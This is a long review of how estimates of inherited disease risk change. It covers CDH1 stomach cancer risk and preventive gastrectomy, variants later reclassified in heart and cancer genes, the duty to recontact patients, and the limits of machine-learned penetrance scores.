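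The definition may have mattered even less than this. Almost every removed stomach contains T1a lesions, so an all-stage estimate rises as more carriers have preventive surgery and pathologists examine their stomachs. In 2001, when the operation was new, most recorded cancers had presumably caused symptoms and were already advanced. It may therefore be fairer to compare the oldest figures with 10% than with 19%.

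Breast cancer estimates help check how sampling affected the stomach cancer estimates. The early CDH1 studies selected families for stomach cancer but not for breast cancer, so their breast cancer estimates, which ranged from 39% to 52%, should have been less inflated. The estimate was 55% (interval 39% to 68%) in the study by Roberts and colleagues and 37% (26% to 63%) in the 2024 study, and the two intervals largely overlap. If carriers had simply become healthier, or the newer studies had missed many cancers of all kinds, the breast cancer estimates should have fallen sharply too.

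The gap between the 2019 and 2024 studies also narrows for families with two or fewer cases of stomach cancer. In 2019, Roberts and colleagues estimated a risk of 27% for men in these families (interval 15% to 41%). The all-stage estimate for men in the 2024 study was 19.1% (11.5% to 35.9%), so the two intervals largely overlap.

### Living without a stomach

After removing the stomach, the surgeon joins the esophagus directly to the small intestine. Gallanis, Gamble and colleagues (2023), in *Costs of Cancer Prevention*, followed 126 carriers who had this operation at the US National Institutes of Health between 2017 and 2021. None died from the operation, but 18% had major complications, most often a leak where the esophagus and intestine were joined. After a year, body mass index had fallen by a median of 8.1, or about 23 kilograms for someone 1.7 meters tall, and 15% of patients were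 underweight.

Of the 68 patients followed for at least two years, 64 (94%) had at least one lasting complication. Fifty had bile reflux, and in 17 it was severe enough to interfere with daily activities. Twenty needed iron infusions. Sixteen changed jobs, often because nausea, fatigue or the need to eat frequent small meals made the old job impossible. Five developed new depression or anxiety, two divorced, and one became dependent on alcohol. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these events would have happened without the surgery. During the same period, four patients married and four women gave birth to healthy children.

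Scores on standard quality-of-life questionnaires dropped in the first month and returned to their starting level within 6 to 12 months. These scores are limited evidence of recovery, because only 11 of the 54 patients who filled in the questionnaires before surgery did so at two years, and the researchers concluded that the questions did not capture many of the patients' difficulties.

In Melbourne, 30 of 69 patients had complications, most commonly a narrowing of the new join that doctors had to stretch. Surgeons at Stanford University reported much better results.

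### The surgeons' case

*Surgery for Hereditary Diffuse Gastric Cancer* (Forrester, Foster and colleagues, 2022) makes a strong argument for operating. From 2004 the Stanford team recommended stomach removal to 43 carriers, all with a family history of the disease. Eight already had symptoms, and in seven of these the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Two years after surgery, five of the eight had died of the cancer.

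Twenty-two carriers had their stomachs removed before they had any symptoms. Endoscopy had found cancer in only three of them, but pathologists found it in 21 of the removed stomachs. All 21 cancers were confined to the surface layers and had not spread to the lymph nodes. None of the 22 patients had a surgical complication. The team followed 15 of them for a median of nine years. These patients lost a median of 23% of their body weight but were not underweight. About 40% had bile reflux that medicine controlled. All 15 had returned to work and said they would have the operation again.

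The surgeons concluded that carriers should not wait for a positive biopsy, because endoscopy is unreliable and symptoms come too late. They counted only one of the 22 operations as unnecessary, the one in which the stomach contained no cancer.

That count assumes that every tiny lesion would have become dangerous. The team had expected to find cancer in 70% of the stomachs, because carriers' lifetime risk was then thought to be 70%, and saw the 95% it found as further support for surgery. But the 70% was an estimate of how many carriers develop stomach cancer, mostly cancer that makes them ill, while the 95% was the share of stomachs with lesions visible under a microscope. If the lifetime risk of advanced cancer is 10%, about 2 of the 22 patients would have developed it. At 38%, the figure for carriers with three affected close relatives, about 8 would have. Between 14 and 20 of the operations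 would therefore have prevented no advanced cancer, although nobody could have known which ones.

The comparison of survival shows that advanced stomach cancer is often fatal, but not that surgery saves more lives than regular endoscopy. Thirteen carriers declined the operation, and the team had no results for them. It also did not set up a comparison group under surveillance, because "our bias was that gastrectomy was the best approach". The patients' satisfaction matters, but they had been told of a 70% risk and then learned that their stomachs contained cancer. Someone told that her risk had been 10% might judge the same operation differently.

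For some families, the case for surgery remains strong at any published estimate. Cavallaro and colleagues describe an Italian family in which two sisters died of stomach cancer at 18 and 23, and two of their brothers developed fatal stomach cancers at 41 and 44. Two women in the next generation had the variant. Each had lost a parent and three aunts or uncles to the disease, and they had their stomachs removed at 18 and 22. Pathologists found no cancer in either stomach. A third brother in the older generation also had the variant but was reluctant to have surgery or regular endoscopies. He developed symptoms in 2020 and later died of stomach cancer.

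### Surveillance in place of surgery

About 30% of carriers decline surgery, according to van der Sluis and colleagues. The largest study of carriers who have regular endoscopies instead is Asif and colleagues' report on 270 carriers at the National Institutes of Health, summarized in The ASCO Post's *Endoscopic Surveillance in Patients at Risk for Hereditary Diffuse Gastric Cancer*. Doctors performed 467 endoscopies and took 38,803 biopsies over a median follow-up of 31 months. They found two cancers that had grown deep into the stomach wall, neither of which had reached the lymph nodes. They found no stage III or IV cancer, and nobody died of stomach cancer.

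The biopsies still missed most early lesions. Of 42 carriers who had clear biopsies and then chose surgery, 39 had cancer in the removed stomach. But the researchers called surveillance an acceptable alternative for people who decline surgery, because few lesions progressed.

Two and a half years is a short time to test a lifetime strategy. Added up across all carriers, the study covers roughly 700 years of observation, so two deep cancers mean a rate of about 0.29% a year. If that rate held from age 30 to 80, about 13% of carriers would develop such a cancer, close to the 2024 estimate. But with only two cases, the results are consistent with any lifetime risk from about 2% to 40%. More than a third of the carriers had their stomachs removed during the study, and they may have been the ones most likely to develop advanced cancer.

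A 2025 study from the same center, by Gallanis and colleagues, covered 188 carriers under 40, the group that guidelines most encouraged to have surgery. Of these, 104 chose surveillance and 67 chose surgery. None of those under surveillance developed advanced cancer over a median of two years, though endoscopists had found signet ring cells in 37 of them.

Carriers with signet ring cells on biopsy were more likely to choose surgery, but the finding should hardly change their decision. In this study, 93% of the removed stomachs had these lesions. If the same is true of all carriers, and every advanced cancer starts from such a lesion, a positive result from even a perfect test would raise a carrier's estimated risk only from 10% to 10.8%, because almost every carrier would test positive. The 2024 study likewise found no significant difference in risk between carriers with and without signet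 ring cells on biopsy. Gallanis and colleagues argue that surgery prompted by a positive biopsy is often overtreatment.

Young people can still have advanced disease, however. Three of the 188 already had metastatic stomach cancer when they enrolled, at ages 28 to 33, and another patient, aged 33, had invasive cancer at the first endoscopy. Some of them may have come to the center because they were ill, so the study cannot show how common advanced disease is at that age. The good results under surveillance apply to people whose first endoscopy found nothing worse than tiny lesions.

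If nearly everyone has lesions, their number might be more informative than their presence. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of early cancer burden in CDH1 pathogenic variant carriers*, counted the lesions in 53 stomachs removed in Cambridge, England. The median was 13, but six stomachs had none and one had 273. The number of positive biopsies before surgery distinguished people with more than 30 lesions from those with 20 or fewer fairly well (88% discrimination). But nobody has yet shown that people with more lesions are more likely to develop advanced cancer. The researchers could not test this because patients with three or more positive biopsies usually had surgery soon afterward.

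Wu and colleagues also followed 93 carriers through 499 endoscopies, for a median of 39 months. The number of positive biopsies rose by an estimated 2.6% every six months, which could easily be chance. At 6.8%, the upper end of the confidence interval, the number would nearly double in five years. None of the 36 people who had one or two positive biopsies and then returned for further endoscopies developed advanced cancer. The researchers consider yearly examinations safe for this group, instead of the six-monthly ones then in use.

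Wu and colleagues excluded one patient whose case supports the surgeons' side, because that patient's treatment departed from guidelines. The patient had a visible 15-millimeter lesion that biopsies confirmed as cancer, refused stomach removal, and had the lesion cut out through an endoscope instead. The next three examinations, six months apart, found nothing. At the fourth, the lining still looked normal, but random biopsies contained cancer. The removed stomach had extensive cancer in its deeper layers, with little at the surface, and the cancer had spread to lymph nodes. The patient died eight years after treatment. Excluding the case was defensible, but it removed a serious failure of surveillance from the results. The case does not show that surveillance fails people with one or two tiny lesions, since doctors had advised this patient to have surgery from the start.

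In Melbourne, by contrast, both cancers that had grown beyond T1a looked suspicious at endoscopy. They were found among 69 removed stomachs, 56 of which contained signet ring cells. A consortium of twelve academic centers is now looking for features that distinguish advanced cancers from early ones, because no single hospital sees enough advanced cancers among carriers to do this alone. Its 2026 report, *Factors Associated with Gastric Signet Ring Cell Carcinoma*, draws on patient records from 1998 to 2025.

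### Guidelines from 1999 to 2026

The consortium's first guidelines, in 1999, made preventive surgery depend on a carrier's risk at their age. In 2010 the consortium recommended surgery from age 20, regardless of endoscopy results. In 2015 it recommended surgery between 20 and 30, again regardless of endoscopy results, but added that doctors should consider how early relatives had fallen ill. It advised yearly endoscopy for carriers who chose to delay surgery.

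Blair, McLeod and colleagues set out the current guidance in *Hereditary Diffuse Gastric Cancer* (2020). They knew the 2019 estimates and wrote that risk clearly varies between families, but still advised carriers from families with confirmed diffuse stomach cancer to consider surgery, generally between the ages of 20 and 30. For carriers with no such family history, they advised doctors to offer yearly endoscopy and to consider surgery, "giving careful attention to the uncertain gastric cancer risk". Yen describes the guidance as recommending surgery for all carriers, which is stricter than its wording. Blair and colleagues rated the evidence for their recommendations as low to moderate.

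The 2020 guidelines also widened access to testing. For example, women with lobular cancer in both breasts now qualified if they were diagnosed before age 70, rather than 50. Wider testing was bound to find more carriers from families with little or no stomach cancer, for whom the consortium had no reliable risk figure. eviQ's *CDH1 risk management*, the Australian guidance, supports surgery because stomach cancer is so often fatal, but it too describes the risk as unclear for carriers with no family history of the disease.

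US practice has since moved toward endoscopic surveillance. Wu and colleagues report that recent US guidelines offer carriers without signs of advanced cancer a choice between surgery and endoscopy. Yen often advises carriers against surgery at age 20 unless their family history is strong. At the National Institutes of Health, carriers under 40 who enrolled after mid-2019 were more likely to choose surveillance than those who enrolled earlier.

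The international guidelines are changing more slowly. The consortium met in Porto in 2024, and new guidelines were expected to follow, according to the review *Hereditary diffuse gastric and lobular breast cancer syndrome*. Alex Boussioutas, a consortium member and one of the Melbourne researchers, told the limbic in *Should every CDH1 carrier have their stomach removed?* that the guidelines were being rewritten as opinion shifted toward surveillance. The Cambridge and Melbourne studies, both published in July 2026, cited the 2020 version, and the consortium does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. A carrier whose doctor follows the international guidelines is therefore still getting advice that predates the 2024 estimate.

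### Old figures that remain in use

Outdated estimates have lasted even longer in the medical literature. *Gastric Cancer*, a review from November 2026, gives carriers' risk by age 80 as 70% for men and 56% for women, the 2015 figures. *Genetic tumor syndromes in female cancer*, from January 2026, gives a range of 33% to 70%. The Stanford surgeons still put the risk at about 70% in 2022, three years after Roberts and colleagues published a much lower figure. An estimate of 70% may have been fair for the most severely affected families, but a doctor who looks up the risk in one of these articles could tell a man with no affected relatives that his risk is seven times the current estimate.

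Patients are also likely to find the old figures, which may be the first that many carriers read. Fasaye says that online educational material is often out of date, and that the fact sheets laboratories attach to test results can take a while to include new data.

New figures can also mislead when authors repeat them without their definitions. In the summary of their review, van der Sluis and colleagues give the risk of advanced cancer as 13% to 19%, but that is the 2024 estimate for cancer of all stages. Gallanis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the risk might be as low as 7% to 10% for people with no family history, but those figures are averages across families with and without such a history.

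FORCE, a patient organization, cites US guidelines for a table that lists men's risk as 37% to 42% for any stomach cancer and 10% for advanced stomach cancer. The range comes from the 2019 studies, while the 10% figure comes from the 2024 study, which used different families and a different method. Comparing them would suggest that about a quarter of the cancers become advanced, but within the 2024 study alone, the risks were 19% and 10%, so more than half of the counted cancers were advanced.

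## 2015–2026: Reclassified variants and people who had already acted

In the disputes over BRCA and CDH1, researchers agreed that the variants cause cancer but disagreed about how often. Many other variants were mistakenly classified as causing a disease. Laboratories correct these mistakes by reclassifying the variants, sometimes years after patients and their relatives have acted on the original classification.

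### How a laboratory labels a variant

Laboratories generally give a variant one of five labels: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. Under US guidelines, "likely" means more than 90% certainty, as *Mutation severity spectrum of rare alleles in the human genome* explains. Staff choose a label by combining several kinds of evidence. *Functional Characterization of a Spectrum of Novel Romano-Ward Syndrome KCNQ1 Variants*, for example, used databases showing how common each variant is, earlier reports, experiments on the altered protein, software predictions, and data on whether the variant and the disease occurred in the same relatives.

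A variant's estimated penetrance can drop while its label stays the same, because the label concerns only whether the variant can cause disease. A variant in the gene HOXB13 at first seemed to multiply the risk of prostate cancer by 20. Wright and colleagues put the odds ratio at about 4 in UK Biobank, close to the 3.5 from another population study. For a Finnish variant in the breast cancer gene PALB2, the odds ratio was 11.3 when researchers used patients from affected families and 3.9 when they used unselected patients. Both variants raise the risk of cancer, so both labels were correct.

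A wrong assumption about penetrance can still produce a wrong label. Many laboratories reject a suspected variant if they find it in healthy relatives, according to *The effect of ascertainment on penetrance estimates for rare variants*. Suppose a patient's healthy aunt has the variant, and the disease has no other cause. If the laboratory assumes that 90% of carriers fall ill, it will cut the odds that the variant is harmful by 90%. If the true penetrance is 10%, it should cut them by only 10%, because most carriers would be healthy anyway. Laboratories can also err in the other direction. Under current rules, they may call a variant pathogenic because it is rare and software predicts severe damage, but many such variants turn out to have little effect.

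### Variants too common to cause the disease

Large DNA databases gave researchers a simple way to catch false labels. If a variant is much more common than the disease, it cannot make many of its carriers ill:

penetrance ≤ share of people with the disease / share of people with the variant.

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that can kill young athletes without warning, affects about 1 in 500 people (0.2%). A database listed a variant called K247R as a cause, but 27.1% of Black Americans had it. Even if every Black American with the disease had the variant, its penetrance could be no higher than 0.2 / 27.1, or about 0.7%.

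Lek, Karczewski and colleagues built ExAC and left out people with severe childhood diseases. In *Analysis of protein-coding genetic variation in 60,706 humans* (2016), they reported that the average person in the collection carried about 54 supposedly disease-causing variants. Most of these variants fail this test. About 41 of them occurred at a frequency above 1% in at least one population.

The researchers then reviewed the evidence for 192 of these common variants by hand. Only nine had enough support for a link to disease, usually a mild disease or one that many carriers never get. Another 163 met the criteria for benign or likely benign, including 18 for which earlier researchers had reported experiments supporting a link to disease. One variant was thought to cause fatal liver failure in childhood in people who inherited two copies. Four adults in ExAC had two copies and no history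 of liver disease, and the two whom researchers could recontact had normal liver function.

The researchers chose the 192 variants for being common, which makes a false label easier to detect than it is on a very rare variant. But expert review also removes many suspicious findings among less common variants. *Identification of Medically Actionable Secondary Findings in the 1000 Genomes* searched 1,092 people's DNA for variants in 56 genes that one database listed as disease-causing. It found 1.48 per person, or about 1,600 in all. After reading the literature and consulting specialists, the researchers kept 0.006 per person, or about seven.

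Another possible explanation is that the volunteers had the diseases and doctors had missed them. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* addressed this by looking only at diseases for which hospitals screen newborns, because missed diagnoses of these should be rare. It found that false labels had become less common in both databases.

### Heart patients and the missing comparison group

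Some patients received false labels for their variants. In *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016) searched a Boston laboratory's records for five variants that researchers had linked to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy but were common in the general population. These five accounted for about three-quarters of the excess of supposedly harmful heart variants in a US database. Depending on the variant, 2.9% to 27.1% of Black Americans had it, compared with 0.02% to 2.9% of white Americans.

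From 2005 to 2007, the laboratory told seven patients they had a pathogenic or presumed pathogenic variant, which it later reclassified as benign. All seven were of African or unspecified ancestry, and two were teenagers. In five of the seven reports, no other variant looked more harmful. Six other patients received reports that listed one of the same variants as uncertain or disputed. The numbers are small and come from a single laboratory, where only 8% of patients were Black, so they cannot show how often such errors occurred nationally.

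The original studies had compared heart patients with too few healthy people, and apparently with few or no healthy Black people. The comparison groups for the two variants in the seven reports contained 85 and 100 people. One of the variants, G278E, came from a study in France whose patients were mostly of European origin, though some had African ancestry. If the comparison group was mainly European, the variant would have seemed to occur only in patients.

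Manrai and colleagues simulated how a more diverse group would have helped. Each person has two copies of the gene, and G278E makes up 1.57% of copies among Black Americans and 0.0122% among white Americans. With b Black and w white people in the comparison group, the chance of seeing the variant at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0157)²ᵇ × (1 − 0.000122)²ʷ.

| Black share of the comparison group | 100 people | 200 people |
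|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 29% | 49% |
| 50% | 80% | 96% |

The simulation also gave about a 50% chance of classifying the variant as benign with 200 people, 20 of them Black. Doubling the size of an all-white group would have helped far less than including a few Black participants. Finding a variant once among healthy people doesn't prove it is benign, but it would have given the researchers a reason to look further.

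The wrong label could harm relatives more than the patient. Most of the 13 patients already had a clinical diagnosis of heart disease, and the reclassification did not change that. Relatives with the harmless variant faced years of heart checks and advice to give up sports. Relatives without it could stop having checks, even though they might have inherited the real cause. Manrai and colleagues warned that a false positive could make an implanted defibrillator seem more beneficial than it is for a young athlete with a slightly thickened heart and a family history of sudden death. They did not report that any of these patients received a defibrillator for that reason.

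Databases were updated more slowly than the laboratory's classifications. In 2016 one major database still listed four of the five variants as disease-causing. The imbalance between populations also persists. *The average individual genome* (Wright, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) examined DNA from about 900,000 people and found about 50 rare variants of uncertain significance per person in known disease genes. People of European ancestry had fewer of these and more variants labeled pathogenic or likely pathogenic, partly because researchers have studied this group more.

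### How often labels change

Most reclassifications affect uncertain results and make them less worrying. *Prevalence of Variant Reclassification Following Hereditary Cancer Genetic Testing* (Mersch, Brown and colleagues, 2018) followed the results of 1.45 million people whom one US laboratory tested between 2006 and 2016. The laboratory reclassified 2,048 of 26,670 uncertain variants, or 7.7%. Of these, 91% became benign or likely benign, and 9% became pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The laboratory moved only 0.7% of variants out of the two pathogenic categories.

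Reclassification affected a larger share of patients, changing 24.9% of all reported uncertain results. Reclassified variants had appeared in about 23 reports each on average, compared with fewer than six for variants that stayed uncertain. A laboratory learns more about variants it sees often, so people with the rarest variants tend to wait longest for an answer. The 7.7% also understates how many classifications will eventually change, because the laboratory had only recently seen some of the variants.

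These figures suggest how poor a basis an uncertain result is for surgery. Suppose 9% of uncertain BRCA variants are harmful and give a woman a 70% lifetime risk of breast cancer, while the rest leave her at the usual 12%. Her expected risk is

0.09 × 70% + 0.91 × 12% ≈ 17%.

That is well below the 30% to 40% at which doctors may recommend a preventive mastectomy to BRCA2 carriers. The calculation is rough because the 9% comes from many cancer genes and only from variants the laboratory resolved. A strong family history would raise her risk whether or not the variant is harmful.

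Whether variants are reclassified toward pathogenic or toward benign probably depends on which patients supply the evidence. *A phenotype enhanced variant classification framework to decrease the burden of variants* (Neves, 2026) describes a study of 209 variants found in patients with one form of long QT syndrome, an inherited disorder of heart rhythm. Adding details of the patients' symptoms and heart tracings cut the number of uncertain variants from 69 to 9. Two specialist centers had already diagnosed these patients, so many of the changes were presumably toward pathogenic. The same method might resolve far fewer variants found in healthy people, who have no symptoms to add to the evidence.

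### Results that clinicians misread

Sometimes a patient has an operation because a clinician misunderstood a result that could have been read correctly at the time. The best-known example is a family that Michael Ackerman and his colleagues described in 2016. After a 13-year-old boy died suddenly, doctors tested his brother in his place. They found a variant in KCNQ1, a gene linked to long QT syndrome, first in the brother and then in other relatives, according to The Scientist's *Genotyping “Surrogates” Misdiagnoses Deadly Heart Condition*. Doctors diagnosed more than 20 family members with the syndrome, and the brother had a defibrillator implanted as a precaution.

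*Reclassification of genetic variants in children with long QT syndrome* lists avoiding triggers and taking beta-blockers as standard prevention for the syndrome, with an implanted defibrillator for patients who still have dangerous episodes or cannot tolerate the drugs. When the family sought a second opinion, none of the relatives Ackerman's team examined had symptoms, and their heart tracings were normal at rest and during exercise. The team then analyzed the dead boy's DNA and found that he had died of a heart muscle disease caused by a different genetic defect, which none of his relatives had.

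By then the brother's device had given him two unnecessary shocks, according to Mayo Clinic's *Sudden cardiac death of teen reminds physicians of promises, challenges*. Removing a defibrillator takes another operation. Ackerman also said that 40% of patients who came to the clinic with a long QT diagnosis left without it. Those patients were seeking a specialist's opinion, and many probably had doubtful diagnoses to begin with. Still, in this family a careful examination and a test of the boy's own DNA would have prevented the error.

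Similar misreadings have led to surgery to prevent cancer. In a lawsuit filed in Oregon in 2017, a woman alleged that clinicians had wrongly told her she had Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel and uterine cancer. She had her breasts and uterus removed, and later learned that the laboratory had not found a harmful variant. The complaint gives only her side, but the alleged error was in reading the report, not in the science behind it.

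Some surgeons also treat uncertain results as if they were positive. Kurian, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Gaps in Incorporating Germline Genetic Testing Into Treatment Decision-Making*, surveyed US surgeons who operate on breast cancer. Half of those with few breast cancer patients said they managed women with an uncertain BRCA variant the same way as women with a pathogenic one, as did about a quarter of those with many. In the hospital records described earlier, 9.9% of breast cancer patients with uncertain variants had a double mastectomy. Some of those women would have chosen it anyway because of family history or fear of a second cancer, so the figure doesn't show how many operations resulted from misread results.

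Misread results and false labels require different preventive measures. A genetic counselor could have corrected the Oregon woman's alleged diagnosis on the day the report arrived. The laboratory's report on the Boston heart patients was itself wrong, so a counselor could not have helped them. Those patients needed the laboratory to have better comparison data, and later needed someone to tell them that the label had changed.

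### Who must tell the patient

Manrai and colleagues write that when a laboratory reclassifies a variant from pathogenic to benign, it often contacts the doctor who ordered the test, though it has no obligation to. The doctor then has to reach the patient and any relatives who had the test. If the laboratory, the doctor and the patient each passed on the news 80% of the time, about half the relatives would hear it (0.8³ = 51%). Manrai and colleagues could not tell from the Boston records whether anyone had recontacted the affected families.

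Professional bodies support recontacting patients but do not make any one party fully responsible for it. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics' 2019 statement, *Patient re-contact after revision of genomic test results*, describes recontact as a responsibility shared by the laboratory, the ordering clinician and the patient. The European Society of Human Genetics, in *Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services* (2019), calls recontact justifiable and, where possible, desirable when new information would be useful to the patient, but says any system must be affordable and consistent with what patients agreed to.

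The best argument for a firmer duty to recontact patients is that the laboratory knows when a variant has been reclassified and the patient does not. Asking patients to check back regularly puts the burden on the people least able to tell when a check is worthwhile. An outdated classification also continues to influence decisions after a woman has had surgery, because her sister or daughter may be about to make the same choice.

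The workload is a serious objection to recontacting patients. The laboratory that Mersch and colleagues studied issued nearly 60,000 amended reports in 11 years, and each one could require a doctor to find a patient and explain the result. Patients move, change their names and change doctors, and the clinician who ordered the test may have retired. The news can also cause distress. Manrai and colleagues mention confusion and distrust, and someone who learns that she lost a healthy organ because of a misclassified variant may gain nothing medically from knowing.

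These objections are better reasons for deciding which patients to tell first than for telling no one. Most reclassifications change an uncertain result to a benign one, which should make little difference if the doctor handled the uncertain result properly. The most urgent cases are variants newly classified as pathogenic, and variants no longer classified that way when a patient or relative might still act on the old result. At the time of testing, a clinic could ask each patient whether she would want to hear about later changes if she had already had surgery.

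Courts have not settled whether patients must be recontacted when a variant is reclassified. In *Williams v. Quest Diagnostics*, a South Carolina mother alleged that a laboratory had labeled her son's variant uncertain in 2007 although published evidence already linked it to a severe form of epilepsy. The boy died in 2008. She argued that his doctors would have avoided certain seizure drugs had they known. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a genetic testing laboratory can count as a health care provider under the state's malpractice law, but it did not establish a general duty to recontact patients.

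Direct contact seems to work better than relying on families to pass on the news. *Navigator Outreach Helped More Relatives of BRCA Carriers Get Tested* (Le, 2026) describes a trial in which a trained navigator contacted some relatives and arranged for a saliva kit by mail, while others received a letter through the patient. The relatives contacted by the navigator were more likely to complete testing. Of all the relatives tested, 46% had a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant. The trial concerned first tests, not corrections, but a correction sent through the patient would probably meet the same obstacles.

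Recontact is also easier when one organization can identify everyone affected. In September 2026, הדר reported in *שוב תקלה בבדיקת סקר גנטי* that a faulty kit in Israel might have missed a BRCA1 variant in some women. Staff rechecked more than 90,000 tests, found 100 doubtful samples and planned to call those women back for a new blood test. A laboratory that reclassifies a variant could similarly search its records for everyone who has it.

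This system handles a fall in estimated penetrance poorly, because the variant's label stays the same. When the estimated risk of advanced stomach cancer for CDH1 carriers fell to about 10% in 2024, their variants were still classified as pathogenic, so laboratories had no reclassification to report. A carrier who had put off surgery could learn of the new figure only if her doctor followed the research or she found it herself. A duty to recontact patients only when a label changes would miss this revision, the largest in this history.

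### Old tests that missed harmful variants

A reassuring result can also be out of date. Halpert (2026), in *Por qué los médicos instan a las mujeres a repetir las pruebas*, and Vohnoutka (2026), in *Have Genetic Testing For Cancer Risk Years Ago?*, report that in October 2026 doctors urged women who had cancer-risk tests years ago to ask about repeating them. Newer tests detect many more harmful variants, so a woman whose old test was negative may carry one that the laboratory never looked for.

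Repeat testing can also replace one diagnosis with another. Zhang, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic Reassessment Reveals Catecholaminergic Polymorphic Ventricular Tachycardia in Sisters*, describe a 29-year-old woman diagnosed with long QT syndrome in childhood, after her sister's cardiac arrest. Her heart tracing had been borderline. Updated testing pointed to a different inherited rhythm disorder in both sisters. Unlike the relatives in Ackerman's study, the sisters did have a dangerous heart condition, but their doctors had treated them for the wrong one for years.

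## 2022–2026: Machine-learned risk scores and their training populations

Most variants are too rare to study the way geneticists studied BRCA1 or CDH1. *Phenotype first* (Halbritter and Olinger, 2026) reports that nearly half the variants in ClinVar, a public database of laboratories' classifications, were labelled "uncertain significance" in January 2024. Even for most variants with a firm label, doctors have no penetrance figure to give a patient. Researchers are trying to fill this gap with machine-learned models, which can draw on millions of health records instead of a few hundred families. But people also enter hospital records for particular reasons, so these models have their own ascertainment problems.

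### Estimating penetrance from hospital records

Forrest, Vy and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning-based penetrance of genetic variants*, scored 1,648 rare variants in 31 genes. They first trained a model for each of ten inherited diseases on the health records of 1,347,298 people, nearly all of them patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Each model is a series of small decision trees, in which every new tree reduces the errors left by the earlier ones. The model uses routine laboratory results, vital signs and basic facts such as age and sex to estimate the probability that a person has the disease.

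The researchers then applied the models to about 29,000 people in BioMe, a separate Mount Sinai collection of gene sequences and health records. For each variant, they combined its carriers' disease scores into one number, adjusted for age, sex, body mass index and ancestry. They call this number ML penetrance.

Halbritter and Olinger describe how this worked for polycystic kidney disease, in which cysts gradually damage the kidneys. The training data included 1,792 patients identified from ultrasound findings or diagnosis codes. The model relied mostly on creatinine, urea nitrogen and estimated filtration rate, which show how well the kidneys clear waste from the blood. It did not use scans, which would show the cysts themselves.

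### What the 0-to-1 score means

The score measures how closely a carrier's existing records resemble those of people with a diagnosis. Mount Sinai (2025) describes it as reflecting the likelihood of developing the disease, but it is not tied to a stated age, so it is not a lifetime risk, or penetrance in the usual sense.

People with polycystic kidney disease often keep normal kidney function for decades while the cysts grow. A 30-year-old carrier with normal blood tests would therefore get a low score, even if her kidneys will fail at 60. Adjusting for age makes it fairer to compare a variant found mostly in young people with one found mostly in old people, but it does not predict what will happen to either group.

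A variant can also score high for a reason unrelated to the gene. Diabetes and high blood pressure damage the kidneys and can produce blood test results much like those of polycystic disease. If a variant has only two known carriers and one of them has diabetic kidney disease, that person's results may raise the variant's score.

### How well the scores match outcomes

As expected, the scores were highest for variants labeled pathogenic and for those that disable the gene, lower for uncertain variants and lowest for benign ones. Common variants had lower scores than rare ones. Laboratory experiments on three genes, including BRCA1, also supported the scores.

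The link with actual diagnoses was weaker. Among carriers of variants in the polycystic kidney genes, each 0.1 increase in ML penetrance was associated with 11% higher odds of chronic kidney disease, and the increase for cystic kidney disease itself was no larger. At that rate, the odds of either diagnosis would be at most about twice as high (1.11^7.2) at a score of 0.89 as at 0.17. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, the odds would be about 40 times as high. The comparison is rough because random error in the scores weakens the association and records miss some diagnoses, but it suggests that the score is more useful for ranking variants than for telling a carrier her risk.

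The values 0.17 and 0.89 belong to two uncertain variants that Halbritter and Olinger use as examples, each with two carriers in the data. Both carriers of the high-scoring variant had kidney stones, acute kidney failure and chronic kidney disease, while neither carrier of the low-scoring one had any kidney diagnosis. The reported confidence interval for the high score was 0.72 to 0.97, which seems far too narrow for a statement about carriers in general. If two out of two carriers are ill, a standard interval for the share of all carriers who fall ill runs from 16% to 100%. Continuous laboratory data add some information only about the two carriers observed.

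Some of the checks are also less independent than they look. Eight carriers of high-scoring variants that disable a polycystic kidney gene had much lower kidney filtration rates than expected, but the model uses filtration rate to calculate the score. The finding is independent evidence only if their rates fell after the measurements the model used. Mount Sinai says the team plans to track whether people with high-risk variants later develop disease, which would be a much better test.

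### Who appears in hospital records

Hospital data overrepresent people who need care. *A deep learning transformer model predicts high rates of undiagnosed rare disease*, which used a larger extract of the same Mount Sinai records, describes the hospital's patients as likely to be significantly less healthy than UK Biobank's volunteers. Doctors also order more tests for people they suspect are ill, so a healthy carrier may have few results for a model to use. A patient diagnosed at another hospital can look healthy in the data.

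BioMe is probably closer to the general population. *The landscape of rare genetic variation associated with inflammatory bowel disease* reports that Mount Sinai recruited BioMe's members at primary care clinics without specific criteria. But they all used one hospital system and agreed to join.

When Forrest and colleagues compared variants found in both New York's BioMe biobank and UK Biobank, the two sets of scores matched only weakly. Halbritter and Olinger take this as a sign that penetrance depends on context and that the scores may not transfer well between populations. Alternatively, scores based on a handful of carriers may be too noisy to match well, even if penetrance is the same in both places. Either way, a doctor elsewhere should hesitate to use a New York score for a single variant.

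Blair and Risch studied about 24,000 carriers of more than 6,000 variants predicted to disable one copy of a gene, covering 91 diseases. They found that reduced penetrance, where some carriers stay healthy, was widespread even after they accounted for missed diagnoses, incomplete records and variants wrongly predicted to disable the gene. They then trained models to predict penetrance from features of the variants, on the theory that some damaged genes still partly work.

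### Predicting harm from the variant alone

Other models predict whether a missense variant, which changes one amino acid in a protein, will damage the protein. They do not use health records. Forrest and colleagues found only a weak correlation between ML penetrance and the scores of AlphaMissense, the best known of these models.

Google DeepMind released AlphaMissense in 2023, building on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The developers trained it to distinguish variants seen in people and other primates, which they labeled harmless, from possible variants that nobody had observed, which they labeled harmful. These labels are crude, since many unobserved variants are harmless but rare. They are especially unreliable for variants from populations that few studies have sequenced, the same problem that misled the Boston heart laboratory. The developers then used ClinVar to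 calibrate the scores and set cutoffs so that about 90% of variants in each of the two firm categories would match ClinVar's labels.

popEVE, from 2025, starts with models that have learned from many species which protein changes evolution tolerates. It then uses human DNA data to put different genes on a common scale. If healthy people often carry apparently damaging variants in a gene, damage to that gene probably matters less, so popEVE lowers the scores of its variants. Like AlphaMissense, it does not use clinical labels for its main training.

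Neither score measures penetrance, the share of carriers who fall ill. An AlphaMissense score of 0.9 means roughly a 90% chance that experts would call the variant pathogenic.

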